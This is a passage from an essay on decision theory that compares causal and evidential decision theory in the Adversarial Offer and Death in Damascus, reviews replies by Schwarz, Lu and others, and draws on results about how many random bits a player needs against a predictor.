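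But an agent with matching probabilities can still be predictable. Soares and Levinstein assume that a follower of CDT will toss a "pseudo-random" mental coin, biased to match his final probabilities. A better-informed predictor can see a pattern in how the coin lands that the agent can't. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent values his life at $1,000, staying in Damascus is free and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. His deliberation settles on a 0.5005 probability of staying. Death can foresee how the coin will land, so the agent always dies, and nearly half the time he also pays $1 to flee to Aleppo.

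### Ratifiable options

Another repair is ratificationism, which holds that a rational agent chooses only ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best, by CDT's standard, once the agent knows that he will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

In the Adversarial Offer, none of the three pure options qualifies. If the buyer knows that he will take B1, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B2 is full, so he expects to lose $0.25 on B1 and would expect to gain $1.25 from B2. The same goes for B2, with the boxes reversed. If he knows that he will decline, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that both boxes are full, so he would expect to gain at least $1.25 from either.

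Oesterheld and Conitzer find that if the buyer can toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, his only ratifiable option is to take each box with probability one half. If he knows he will do this and thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box, each box has an expected gain of $0.50, and so does tossing the coin, so he has nothing better to switch to. An uneven mix would not be ratifiable, because he would expect her to predict the box he was more likely to take, and would then prefer the other one.

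Ratificationism therefore requires the buyer to toss the coin, whereas orthodox CDT only permits it. Tossing is no more valuable than it was before, but deciding on any other option makes some alternative look better. The argument also depends on what the buyer expects the seller to do when she foresees a toss. If he knows that she guesses B1 whenever she cannot tell which box he will take, then he knows that B2 will be full if he plans to toss, so taking B2 looks better than tossing and no option is ratifiable. The same is true if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss.

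Oesterheld and Conitzer's main objection is that a theory of choice should also work for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. Under ratificationism, a buyer without an unpredictable coin has no acceptable option, even though he could keep his dollar by not buying.

### Remaining undecided in the sale

Wolfgang Schwarz gave the fullest reply on behalf of deliberational CDT in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's "orthodox CDT" uses the beliefs the buyer had before deliberating. He prefers a version in which any option the buyer chooses must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. On this version, the buyer can't rationally choose B1, B2 or nothing, and should remain undecided between the boxes.

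If the seller can't predict which box the agent will end up choosing, the agent takes a full box half the time and makes an average of $0.50, while a follower of EDT declines to buy and makes nothing. The agent also has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel the sale, because he expects to gain from it on Tuesday.

The reply no longer works if she can foresee which box he will end up with. Suppose she is right three times in four. Remaining undecided is then worth −$0.25, the same as any purchase in the original offer. But while he considers the two predictions equally likely, each box still looks worth $0.50 to him, and declining is worth $0. Every definite choice looks better than remaining undecided, so he can't stay undecided. He can't settle on a definite choice either, and Schwarz concludes that there is no stable choice.

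This happens even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If she can foresee 51 per cent of the time how his indecision will end, remaining undecided is worth $0.47, less than the $0.50 that each box appears to offer. His indecision is stable only if she can do no better than chance, the condition that Oesterheld and Conitzer called being "completely unpredictable".

Schwarz suggests two ways to handle a decision problem without a stable choice. The first is that declining is intuitively better than buying, so the buyer should decline, which avoids the trouble. The second is that the norms of rationality neither permit nor forbid any option. In that case, a buyer who expects to take a box on Tuesday should pay the $0.20 on Monday, as Oesterheld and Conitzer said. Schwarz is not sure how bad this would be, since CDT would not have permitted the purchase that the buyer pays to avoid.

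Neither answer helps the causalist much. The intuition in favour of declining is sound, but it doesn't come from CDT, which always ranks buying at least one of the boxes above buying nothing. And if CDT recommends no option, the buyer must still either buy a box or decline, and if he buys one, he loses 25 cents on average.

Remaining undecided also doesn't help when CDT strictly prefers the option that loses money. Schwarz discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a debt of $100 in the third. Suppose the agent has taken A. If he expects to keep it, he believes A holds $0 and B holds $100. If he expects to swap, he believes A holds the debt and B holds $0. Either way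 he thinks B is worth $100 more than A, so he pays the $60.

If the predictor is infallible, a follower of CDT ends up with an empty box and a $60 loss, while a follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even. Swapping is the stable choice here, so the agent has no indecision at that stage for a tie-breaker to resolve. Schwarz finds this case more troubling than the sale. He compares it to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts debts in the boxes of people who follow CDT but not of those who follow EDT.

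### Paying for an unpredictable coin

The coin has been free so far, but in *Dicing with Death* (2014) Ahmed considers a case where the agent must pay for it. As in Death in Damascus, Death predicts which city a man will go to and waits for him there. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a coin to decide between Aleppo and Damascus. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Accepting would therefore raise the man's chance of surviving from almost zero to one half.

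Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. If x is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus, then by CDT's standard

Aleppo is worth 10x,
Damascus is worth 10(1 − x), and
the coin is worth 5 − d.

Under CDT, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5 for any fee above zero, so a follower of CDT refuses it whatever he believes. EDT values each city at about 0 and the coin at 5 − d, so its followers would pay almost half the value of their lives for the coin. Ahmed thinks that the man obviously ought to pay a small fee, and concludes that CDT is false. Soares and Levinstein agree. In their version a life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so CDT values the coin at $499 and at least one of the cities at $500 or more. They doubt that even a committed causalist would really refuse the coin.

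The buyer in the Adversarial Offer would refuse to pay for an unpredictable coin for the same reason. If he follows CDT, one of the boxes already looks at least as good to him as the coin would if it were free. An EDT follower would pay up to $0.50 for the coin, because without it he would decline the offer and gain nothing.

On Monday, though, he might pay up to $0.75 for a friend to bind him to buy whichever box a coin picks on Tuesday. He expects to lose $0.25 if he chooses a box himself, and would expect to gain $0.50 if the coin chose. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out binding commitments of this kind. On Monday he values being unpredictable on Tuesday, but once Tuesday comes and he could toss the coin himself, he no longer does.

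### What Death can foresee

Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that the man can't settle on either city, and seems bound to end up evenly undecided between them and certain not to buy the coin. Something must then break the tie, and it will look like chance to the man. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the result of this tie-breaker but not that of the merchant's coin. Schwarz separates the four possibilities for what Death can foresee and gives the average payoff under each theory.

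| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the end of indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the end of indecision | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When Death can foresee neither, the undecided man has an even chance of survival without paying anything, while a follower of EDT pays for a coin he doesn't need. When Death can foresee only the coin, the coin is worthless, and EDT allows its follower to decide on Aleppo, where he dies. Schwarz therefore counts two of the four cases against EDT and only one against CDT.

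This count is rather too favourable to CDT. If Death can foresee only the coin, a follower of EDT finds the two cities equally bad, so he too has to break a tie. If he has the same unforeseeable tie-breaker as the follower of CDT, he can also survive half the time. EDT allows him to decide firmly and die instead, but orthodox CDT likewise allows its followers to break ties predictably.

In the case Ahmed has in mind, Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land. Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend indecision in this case. While the man is undecided, he is sure to die, so his present state is worth 0. Each city looks worth 5 and the coin 5 − d, so all three options look better than remaining undecided. If he becomes certain that he will buy the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then looks worth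 5, which is more than the coin because he saves the fee. So he can't settle on the coin either, and no choice or state of indecision is stable.

Schwarz calls this a little awkward but finds it intuitive. To weaken the appeal of the coin, he supposes that using it means losing both arms. A follower of EDT might still use it, if life without arms is worth enough to him. But a man who is sure that he will use the coin must think that Death had to guess where he would go, and so that he could walk to Aleppo with an even chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that it isn't rational to go to either city.

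He also suggests that states of mind can be better or worse even when none of them is stable. A firm decision on a city is worth 0 and a firm decision on the coin is worth 5 − d, so on this measure the man should buy the coin. By the same rule, a buyer facing a seller who can foresee everything should decline, since a firm decision to decline is worth $0 and a firm decision to buy is worth −$0.25. In both cases the causalist would do what EDT recommends. He would have to restrict the rule to problems without a stable choice, however, because in Newcomb's problem it would favour taking one box.

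### Lu's defence

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends buying the merchant's coin, but denies that the man ought to buy it. If Harper is right that a person can become a chance device through reasoning, the man can already randomise without paying the merchant. Even if he can't, he could avoid the fee by tossing his own penny.

Suppose he has neither. Lu then asks how Death could know where he will go. The man himself does not know this when he finishes deliberating, and the story is a decision problem for him only if he finds it credible. Lu considers two explanations. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the man's past behaviour. But the man has never met Death before, and even if he has visited Aleppo every Monday of his life, the meeting gives him a new reason to go elsewhere. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning,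 but the simulation would end, as his reasoning does, at an even split between the cities.

Both replies are weaker against the seller of boxes. She can use other buyers' records instead of the same man's. A simulation can also continue past the point where reasoning stops. If something in the man's brain breaks the tie, a sufficiently detailed copy may break it in the same way. Lu is right that the result looks like chance to the man, but this shows only that he can't predict it. Soares and Levinstein's mental coin, for example, looks random to its owner but not to Death. Lu's doubts are also about a nearly perfect predictor, whereas the seller needs only a small edge.

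Lu then tries to explain away the intuition that the man should pay, using two versions of a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of the shots he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot and leaves a small scar on the hand. In one version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. The gadget deprives him of this information, so it causes more goals, and CDT recommends using it. In the other version, the goalkeeper makes his prediction as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu hopes readers will agree that the gadget now does nothing except leave a scar. Lu thinks people want to buy the merchant's coin because they confuse Death with the goalkeeper who watches until the last moment.

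Some readers probably won't share this reaction. If the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, kickers who choose a side themselves score once in a hundred attempts, while kickers who use the gadget score about half the time. Anyone who thinks these figures matter will use the gadget in both versions. A reader who already accepts CDT will say that these figures don't matter because the goalkeeper has already chosen his side, but Ahmed's case was supposed to test that principle.

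Lu finally concedes that if the story is coherent and the man has no free way to randomise, causalists will do badly. Lu blames the situation rather than the theory, and compares Death to a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal decision theorists. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because such a demon would punish a person for his theory whatever he did, while Death treats everyone alike. The causalist could have the same even chance of survival as anyone else if he paid the fee.

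### The case that troubles causal decision theory

CDT has the most difficulty when the predictor can foresee how the agent will resolve its indecision but can't foresee a coin toss. This is also the most ordinary of Schwarz's four cases. The card players and tennis servers in the previous section left patterns when they chose for themselves, which they would not have done if they had followed a fair coin. A buyer who breaks the tie mentally is therefore likely to give a well-informed seller some advantage, and any advantage makes the buyer's indecision unstable.

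A free coin would protect the buyer from exploitation if he follows a version of CDT that selects stable choices. Once he is sure he will toss it and thinks the seller is equally likely to predict either box, neither box looks better to him than the toss. Any fee removes this stability, because a box then looks better than the coin by the amount of the fee. He would refuse to pay even a tenth of a cent, although the coin could improve his average result by 75 cents.

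If the predictor can also foresee how the coin lands, Death's victim dies under either theory, so this case gives no reason to prefer EDT. The sale does give a reason, because the buyer can decline. A follower of EDT declines and keeps his dollar, while a follower of CDT has no stable choice and loses an average of 25 cents if he ends up buying a box.

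## Sellers who foresee or see the coin toss

A free coin protects a buyer whose version of CDT recommends tossing it, provided that the seller of the boxes can't foresee how it will land. But she may still foresee that he will toss it, and she could use this knowledge. In Ahmed's story, Death can foresee whether the man will accept the merchant's coin, but doesn't use this knowledge.

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he included a rule for this situation. If the predictor expects the agent to randomise consciously, for instance by flipping a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. Without this rule, an agent could exploit a predictor that knew his exact probabilities and put in the million whenever he was more likely to take one box than two. By using a device to take one box with probability 0.8, he would be sure of the million and would also get the extra $1,000 one time in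 five, for an average of $1,000,200. Under Nozick's rule he would average $200. The rule doesn't affect a causalist in Newcomb's problem, because he takes both boxes without randomising, but a similar rule in the Adversarial Offer would remove his main protection.

### Empty boxes for a buyer who tosses

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer's choice will depend on a chance device, and otherwise fills them as before. They argue that even if nobody can predict how a coin will land, the decision to use it should be as predictable as any other.

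If the buyer now tosses a coin and the seller has foreseen it, he pays $1 for an empty box. But CDT no longer guarantees that he will buy. The original argument relied on his knowing that at least one box was full, and he doesn't know that here. Let t be his probability that she predicted a toss. The probabilities that B1 is full and that B2 is full now add up to at least 1 − t instead of at least 1, so he can be sure only that one of the boxes is worth

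(1 − t)/2 × $3 − $1

or more. This is positive if t is below one third. If he puts t at 0.5 and thinks the seller equally likely to have predicted B1 or B2, each box has a 25 per cent chance of being full and an expected value of −$0.25 after the price. He declines and keeps his dollar.

Whether the buyer is safe then depends on his beliefs. If he puts t at 0.2, he gives each box a 40 per cent chance of being full and expects to gain $0.20, so he buys. But if he tosses a coin to break the tie between the boxes, and the seller foresees such tosses three times in four, he loses at least $0.25 on average.

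Ratificationism, which recommended tossing the coin in the original offer, now recommends nothing. Suppose the seller is right three times in four, whatever the buyer does. If the buyer knows that he will toss the coin, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that both boxes are empty. The toss is then worth at most 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so declining looks better. The options without a coin are still unratifiable, as they were in the original offer. Using the coin to decide whether to buy at all doesn't help, because that also makes his choice depend on a chance device. The boxes are then probably empty, and any chance of buying one is worse than declining.

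### Watching for the coin

A seller could avoid this uncertainty by watching the buyer. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, she fills the boxes the day before, according to her prediction of which box he will take. If she then sees him toss a coin, she removes all the money. They also imagine a futuristic seller who can tell from the buyer's brain activity that he is silently reciting a counting rhyme.

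Here, tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty, and CDT takes account of what an act causes. If the seller is sure to notice, tossing a coin to choose between the boxes is worth −$1. More generally, randomising is worth −$1 multiplied by the probability of buying, so a device that makes the buyer buy half the time is worth −$0.50. Declining is worth $0, so a follower of CDT never randomises. But choosing a box without a coin does not affect the contents, so he buys one as in the original offer and loses 25 cents on average.

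The seller doesn't have to notice every toss. Suppose the two boxes look equally good to the buyer, and she notices a toss with probability d. The coin is then worth

(1 − d) × $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50d,

while either box is worth $0.50 if he simply takes it. Any chance of being noticed, however small, makes the coin look worse than a box. If d is 0.1, tossing the coin would earn him 35 cents on average, but he chooses a box himself and loses 25 cents. The risk of being noticed works like the merchant's fee in Ahmed's case, and it also prevents the toss from being ratifiable. A follower of EDT would toss the coin if d were below one third, and otherwise decline.

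A causalist may reply that a seller could not realistically tell whether a buyer is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this is harder than predicting a deterministic choice. It seems much easier if the buyer tosses an ordinary coin, since the seller only has to look. The difficult part is emptying the boxes between the toss and the purchase, because she needs access to them until the last moment.

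### Raising the prize

Oesterheld and Conitzer also sketch a scheme in which the seller can't watch the buyer. She again leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but offers a larger prize to make up for his suspicion that they are empty.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that both boxes are empty, and he is right. In the remaining 10 per cent of sales, the seller puts the prize in the box she expects him not to take, and she is right about his choice three times in four. At least one box has, in his eyes, a probability of 0.1/2 = 0.05 or more of being full, so he is sure to buy if the prize is above $20. The box he takes is actually full with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so she makes money if the prize is below $40. If she offers $30, he expects to gain at least

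0.05 × $30 − $1 = $0.50,

and she expects to make

$1 − 0.025 × $30 = $0.25.

These are the same figures as in the original offer. If t is again his probability that she predicted a toss and a is her accuracy in the other sales, the prize must be between

2/(1 − t) and 1/((1 − t)(1 − a)).

Both limits rise as t rises, and there is always a gap between them if a is above one half. In the table, a is 0.75 and the prize earns her 25 cents per sale. The last column gives the number of sales after which her expected profit is twice its standard deviation.

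| Buyer's probability that both boxes are empty | Range of prizes | Prize that earns her $0.25 per sale | Share of sales in which she pays it | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2–$4 | $3 | 25% | 110 |
| 0.5 | $4–$8 | $6 | 12.5% | 250 |
| 0.9 | $20–$40 | $30 | 2.5% | 1,400 |
| 0.99 | $200–$400 | $300 | 0.25% | 14,000 |
| 0.999 | $2,000–$4,000 | $3,000 | 0.025% | 144,000 |

The prize the seller needs to offer grows without limit as the buyer's probability that both boxes are empty approaches 1, and no prize would persuade a buyer who was certain of it. Such certainty would be hard to justify, though, because a buyer who had it would decline, and a good predictor would have foreseen that and filled both boxes. A more practical obstacle is that the seller must risk thousands of dollars on a $1 sale and wait a long time for a reliable profit.

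The scheme also requires her to beat chance in the sales where she offers a prize, and a buyer who tosses a coin every time can prevent this. Suppose she foresees 90 per cent of his tosses and he knows it. In a thousand sales, she mistakenly leaves a $30 prize in one of the boxes 100 times, and he picks that box about 50 times. She takes in $1,000 and pays out about $1,500.

She can still profit if she foresees his tosses more often than his belief implies. If she foresees 97 per cent of them while he puts t at 0.9, the $30 prize costs her an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × $30 = $0.45 per sale. This can happen even if the buyer judges her skill correctly, because he may not have been sure that he would toss before he decided. His decision to toss is evidence that she predicted it, but orthodox CDT ignores this evidence. A buyer who took it into account would see that the toss was a bad deal.

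### A simulated copy

If the seller predicts by simulation, the buyer's protection depends on whether the buyer's simulated copy tosses the same coin. Cooper and colleagues study a version of the Adversarial Offer in which the seller runs an exact copy of the buyer. If the copy takes one box, the seller puts $3 in the other. If the copy takes neither, the seller puts $3 in a box chosen at random. As far as either can tell, the copy and the original are in the same situation, so they follow the same policy.

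If each of them can randomise independently and both choose by a fair coin, they pick different boxes half the time, and the original gains an average of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Choosing by a fair coin is the best policy for the agent and the only one that the paper's version of CDT supports.

Now suppose that the original buyer and his copy can't randomise independently, so whenever the copy's coin lands heads, the original's does too. Any box the original buys is empty because the copy has already taken it, so the best policy is to buy nothing. The coin tosses could match if the seller copied the buyer's surroundings as well as his mind. Neal notes that a detailed simulation of someone's thoughts would have to include his physical environment, and might reproduce the coins he flips.

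In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who thinks he may be the simulation has a reason to take one box. One might hope that the same thought would persuade him to decline here. Cooper and colleagues show that it doesn't. Suppose the agent expects to buy nothing and gives himself an even chance of being the copy. If he is the copy, taking a box would only change which box holds the money. This makes no difference to his winnings, because he expects the original to take neither. If he is the original, the copy took neither box, so each box is full with probability one half and is worth $0.50 after the price. Taking a box therefore looks better than declining by

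0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25.

If the buyer expects to take B1, CDT favours B2 whether he is the original or the copy. If he is the original, he expects B2 to be full. If he is the copy, taking B2 would put the money in B1, where he expects the original to find it. Likewise, if he expects to take B2, CDT favours B1. Whatever he expects, CDT never recommends declining, as long as he thinks there is some chance that he is the original. The argument assumes that merely finding himself with a choice tells him nothing about what the other one does. Under this assumption, a buyer who shares his coin with his copy can still be exploited, even if he is unsure whether he is a simulation.

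### Whether these sellers are fair

A causalist can object that some of these sellers punish the buyer for how he decides rather than for what he does. Neal makes a similar complaint about Nozick's rule against randomising, which he calls "unmotivated". People commonly randomise in games, and he thinks penalising them for it in Newcomb's problem is as odd as leaving the box empty for agents who used logarithms while deliberating. He adds that the question usually doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because people facing it rarely have a reason to randomise. A buyer in the Adversarial Offer, however, does have a reason.

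Some readers of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper take this objection further. They argue that if a problem's payoffs are allowed to depend on the method of deciding, anyone can design a problem in which a given method does badly, so such problems can't help us decide which method is best. They conclude that a predictor should respond only to the option the agent takes or, if the agent randomises, to a sample of the choices the agent would make.

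One reply relies on Oesterheld and Conitzer's distinction between missing out on a prize and voluntarily losing money. A seller who emptied both boxes for every follower of EDT would make nothing from them, because they would decline to buy. A follower of CDT could also decline when the seller watches the coin toss, but he chooses to buy.

A second reply is that using the coin is itself one of the buyer's options. Ratificationists defend CDT by saying that he should choose a probability of one half for each box. If he chooses these probabilities, a seller who predicts them is predicting his choice. The case would be different if she reacted to his using logarithms to reach a choice he would have made anyway, because using them doesn't affect how likely he is to take each box.

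But it matters whether the predictor reacts to the agent's probabilities or only to sampled choices. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if she foresees any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who is sure that he won't drink can infer that the wine is safe, and according to CDT he should then drink it. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT doesn't support the best policy here under any reasonable theory about which copy he might be.

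They also describe a predictor who only samples. She simulates four independent choices by a buyer who can take either box for $1 or decline. If all four take the same box, she puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, she puts $3 in a random box, and if the choices differ, she leaves both empty. A buyer who always tosses a fair coin between the boxes loses about 81 cents per purchase on average, because the four simulated choices agree only one time in eight. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the best policy is to buy only about 4.6 per cent of the time and, when buying, to take one box about 79 per cent of the time and the other box otherwise. This earns about one cent per offer on average.

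With this predictor, the buyer also has a ratifiable policy, which is to buy about 9.6 per cent of the time and choose evenly between the boxes. Each box then has a one-third probability of being full, so buying and declining both have an expected payoff of zero, and the buyer breaks even on average. More generally, if a predictor reacts only to a fixed number of independently sampled choices, the buyer's average payoff changes gradually as he changes his probabilities, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one policy is ratifiable.

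If the critics are right that a fair predictor may only sample, they can dismiss the seller who leaves the boxes empty whenever she foresees a coin toss. Their objection is weaker against a seller who watches the buyer, because taking out a coin is an act with an ordinary causal consequence. The objection also doesn't help a buyer whose coin always lands the same way as his copy's, because the predictor then responds only to the option the copy takes.

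### Hiding the toss

A ratificationist may finally say that a rational agent should be able to randomise without anyone being able to predict that he will. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the ratificationist might as well then say that Newcomb-like problems are impossible or irrelevant, which would return the discussion to the first replies to their argument.

The buyer would benefit if he could hide his decision to toss a coin. If the seller could not predict whether he would toss or which box he would take, she could only leave the boxes empty at random, and any prize large enough to guarantee a purchase would lose her money on average. But it is hard to see how a follower of ratificationism could keep the decision secret. The theory tells everyone who faces the original offer to toss a coin, so a seller who knows that he follows it can predict that he will. He could toss a second coin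 to decide whether to toss the first, but his choice would still depend on a chance device, and the seller only needs to foresee that it will.

A buyer who fears being watched could randomise in his head instead of tossing a coin. Neal suggests adding up the digits of one's phone number and letting the choice depend on whether the total is even. The buyer probably doesn't know the answer in advance, so it seems random to him. But it may be easier to predict than a coin toss. A seller who knows the rule and the buyer's phone number can work out the answer before he does, and one who could simulate his thoughts in detail might not need to be told the rule.

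He could instead toss a real coin in private after the seller has filled the boxes, and remember the result. To see the toss, she would then have to watch him from the moment she filled them. But CDT doesn't require him to act on the result when he chooses a box. If B1 contains the extra cent, he may take B1 even though the coin picked B2. A seller who foresees this can ignore the coin and put her $3 in B2.

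## What it costs to supply randomness

A buyer who tosses a coin in private can use the result only once, because the seller learns how the coin landed when the buyer takes a box. One toss takes almost no effort, but a buyer who faces the offer thousands of times needs a steady supply of random bits, each the result of one fair toss that only he knows. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out how many bits a player needs in games of this kind, and how much he loses if he has too few.

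### Matching pennies with too few bits

Suppose a player and a guesser play n rounds of matching pennies. In each round, the guesser wins $1 from the player if her call matches what he shows, and loses $1 to him if it doesn't. If the player tosses a fair coin every time, no guesser can do better than break even on average, and he uses n random bits.

Budinich and Fortnow (2018) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if he has only (1 − g)n random bits, where g is between 0 and 1, a guesser can win at least g dollars per round on average. This assumes she knows how he turns bits into plays, but not the bits themselves.

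With k bits, he could have drawn any of 2^k strings, and each leads to one sequence of heads and tails. Before the first round, she lists all these sequences. In each round, she calls whatever most of the remaining sequences show for that round, then strikes out every sequence that disagrees with what he played. His method may also depend on her past calls, but she knows those too, so she can still work out what each string would make him do next.

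To see how much she wins, suppose that a fraction p of the remaining sequences agree with her call. All of them are equally likely, so she is right with probability p and expects to win

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

She also learns something. If she is right, a fraction p of the list survives, and if she is wrong, a fraction 1 − p survives. The logarithm of the length of the list, to base 2, is the number of bits she still doesn't know. It falls on average by

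H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Share of sequences in the majority | Her expected gain | Bits of uncertainty used up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | $0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | $0.80 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | $1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is never below 1. It is exactly 1 when the list splits evenly and when all the sequences agree. Between these points, the curve H(p) lies above the straight line that joins its ends, so the sum is larger. Over n rounds, her expected gain plus the bits used up therefore comes to at least n. He has only (1 − g)n bits to use up, so she must gain at least

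n − (1 − g)n = gn,

or g per round.

Suppose he has four bits for ten rounds. Then g is 0.6, and she starts with a list of 16 sequences. His best plan is to toss a fair coin in four of the rounds and follow a fixed pattern in the others. If he tosses in the first four, her list shrinks from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, and she breaks even on average over those rounds. She then knows what he will do in the last six rounds and wins $6. On average she is right in two of the first four rounds and all of the last six, so her accuracy is 0.8.

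He does worse if he spreads the four bits over more rounds. If 12 of the 16 sequences begin with heads, she expects to win $0.50 in the first round and still has an average of about 3.19 bits to learn. She then expects to win at least $9 − $3.19 = $5.81 in the other nine rounds, for a total of at least $6.31.

Budinich and Fortnow also showed that the bound is exact. A player with 99 bits for 100 rounds can limit his average loss to one cent per round by tossing a coin in 99 of them, but he can't avoid that loss against a guesser who knows his method.

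### Running short of bits in the sale

The lemma also applies to a series of sales, although Budinich and Fortnow do not draw this inference. By the profit formula, a seller with accuracy a who offers a prize just above $2 makes almost 2a − 1 per dollar, and the guesser wins 2a − 1 per round at the same accuracy. So if a follower of CDT buys a box in each of n sales and has only (1 − g)n random bits, a seller who knows his method can make almost g per dollar. For example, if he has four random bits for ten $1 sales and the prize is $2.02, she takes in $10, pays the prize twice on average and keeps $5.96.

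Unlike the player in matching pennies, the buyer can decline to play. A follower of EDT with four random bits would toss a coin in four of the sales and decline the other six. He would gain about four cents in total and lose nothing after his bits ran out. A follower of CDT buys every time, so a shortage of bits costs him money.

A computer program with known code and no secret input supplies no random bits, so the seller's list contains only one sequence, however complicated the program is.

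A poorly chosen secret input helps only a little. Suppose a program bases its choices on its start time, measured to the second, and the seller knows only the day. If the 86,400 possible times are equally likely, the program has about 16.4 bits of randomness. Over 100 sales, the seller can make about 84 cents per dollar, and an ordinary computer could check every possible time.

### Stretching a short seed

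A guesser with limited computing power cannot use the majority method if the list of sequences is too long. A seed of 256 truly random, secret bits would give about 10^77 sequences, far more than any computer could check one by one. A guesser with unlimited computing power would still win at least 74 cents per round over 1,000 rounds. But Budinich and Fortnow note that finding the exact majority is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, which is probably not feasible with realistic computing power.

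A player can take advantage of these limits by using a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it fails to tell the two apart if its advantage over chance shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A buyer needs the next bit to be unpredictable, and in 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a procedure meets this standard exactly when no efficient guesser who has seen the sequence so far can predict the next bit noticeably more than half the time.

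Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no efficient procedure can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. A common candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, which is fast, but nobody has published a fast method for recovering the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

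One generator that Budinich and Fortnow describe starts from a seed with two halves, x and y. The player applies a one-way function f to x repeatedly to get f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. He turns each result into a single bit, which records whether the result has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. He then plays these bits in reverse order. Even if the guesser knew y and the result that produced the bit he had just played, she would have to reverse f to work out the next one. The function f must never give the same output for two different inputs.

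Budinich and Fortnow proved that short random seeds are enough against opponents with limited computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. More exactly, for any δ above zero and any large enough number of rounds n, two such players need only n^δ random bits each, and neither could gain more than a negligible amount by playing differently. If δ is one half, a million rounds would require a thousand bits each.

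To prove one direction, suppose a guesser could win noticeably more than half the time against a player who uses a generator. Someone could then test any sequence by letting her play against it and checking whether she wins a particular round. She would win that round half the time against real coin tosses but more often against the generator, so the test would distinguish the two, which is impossible if the generator meets its definition. In the other direction, if there were no one-way functions, there would be no pseudorandom generators, and an efficient guesser could do slightly better than chance at predicting any player who relied on a short seed.

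Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, call this "the major open problem of cryptography". They show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient guesser can win money on average from any efficient player of matching pennies who has even one random bit too few. The guesser might win very little, however, because she tries to predict only one round and plays at random in the rest. They leave open whether an efficient guesser could win a constant amount per round from a player with a short seed.

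A player who can compute for longer than his opponent may need even fewer bits. Budinich and Fortnow showed that, under a further assumption about the difficulty of certain problems, the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of n. A guesser with as much time as the player could then try every seed, so he is safe only if she has less time than he does.

If one-way functions exist, a program can be nearly as hard to predict as a coin, even for a seller who knows its code. Her advantage over guessing would be far too small for her to profit from a sale priced in whole cents. But the seed must stay secret, and a seller who copies the program's entire memory also copies the seed.

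### Games that need fewer bits

Hubáček and colleagues extended the result about matching pennies to all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If equilibrium play requires at least b bits in a single round, it requires at least bn bits over n rounds. They measure bits by the average uncertainty H, which needn't be a whole number. In rock-paper-scissors, b is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the buyer has to take one of the boxes with prizes of $3 and $6, his minimax mix of two thirds and one third requires about 0.92 bits per sale. A player who falls short of bn bits by a fixed proportion loses at least some fixed amount per round to an opponent with enough computing power.

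The number of random bits has to grow with the number of rounds because one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player is predictable in a round, the other can profit at once. The predictable player can't deter this by threatening worse treatment later, because the other can always secure the value of the game in each remaining round.

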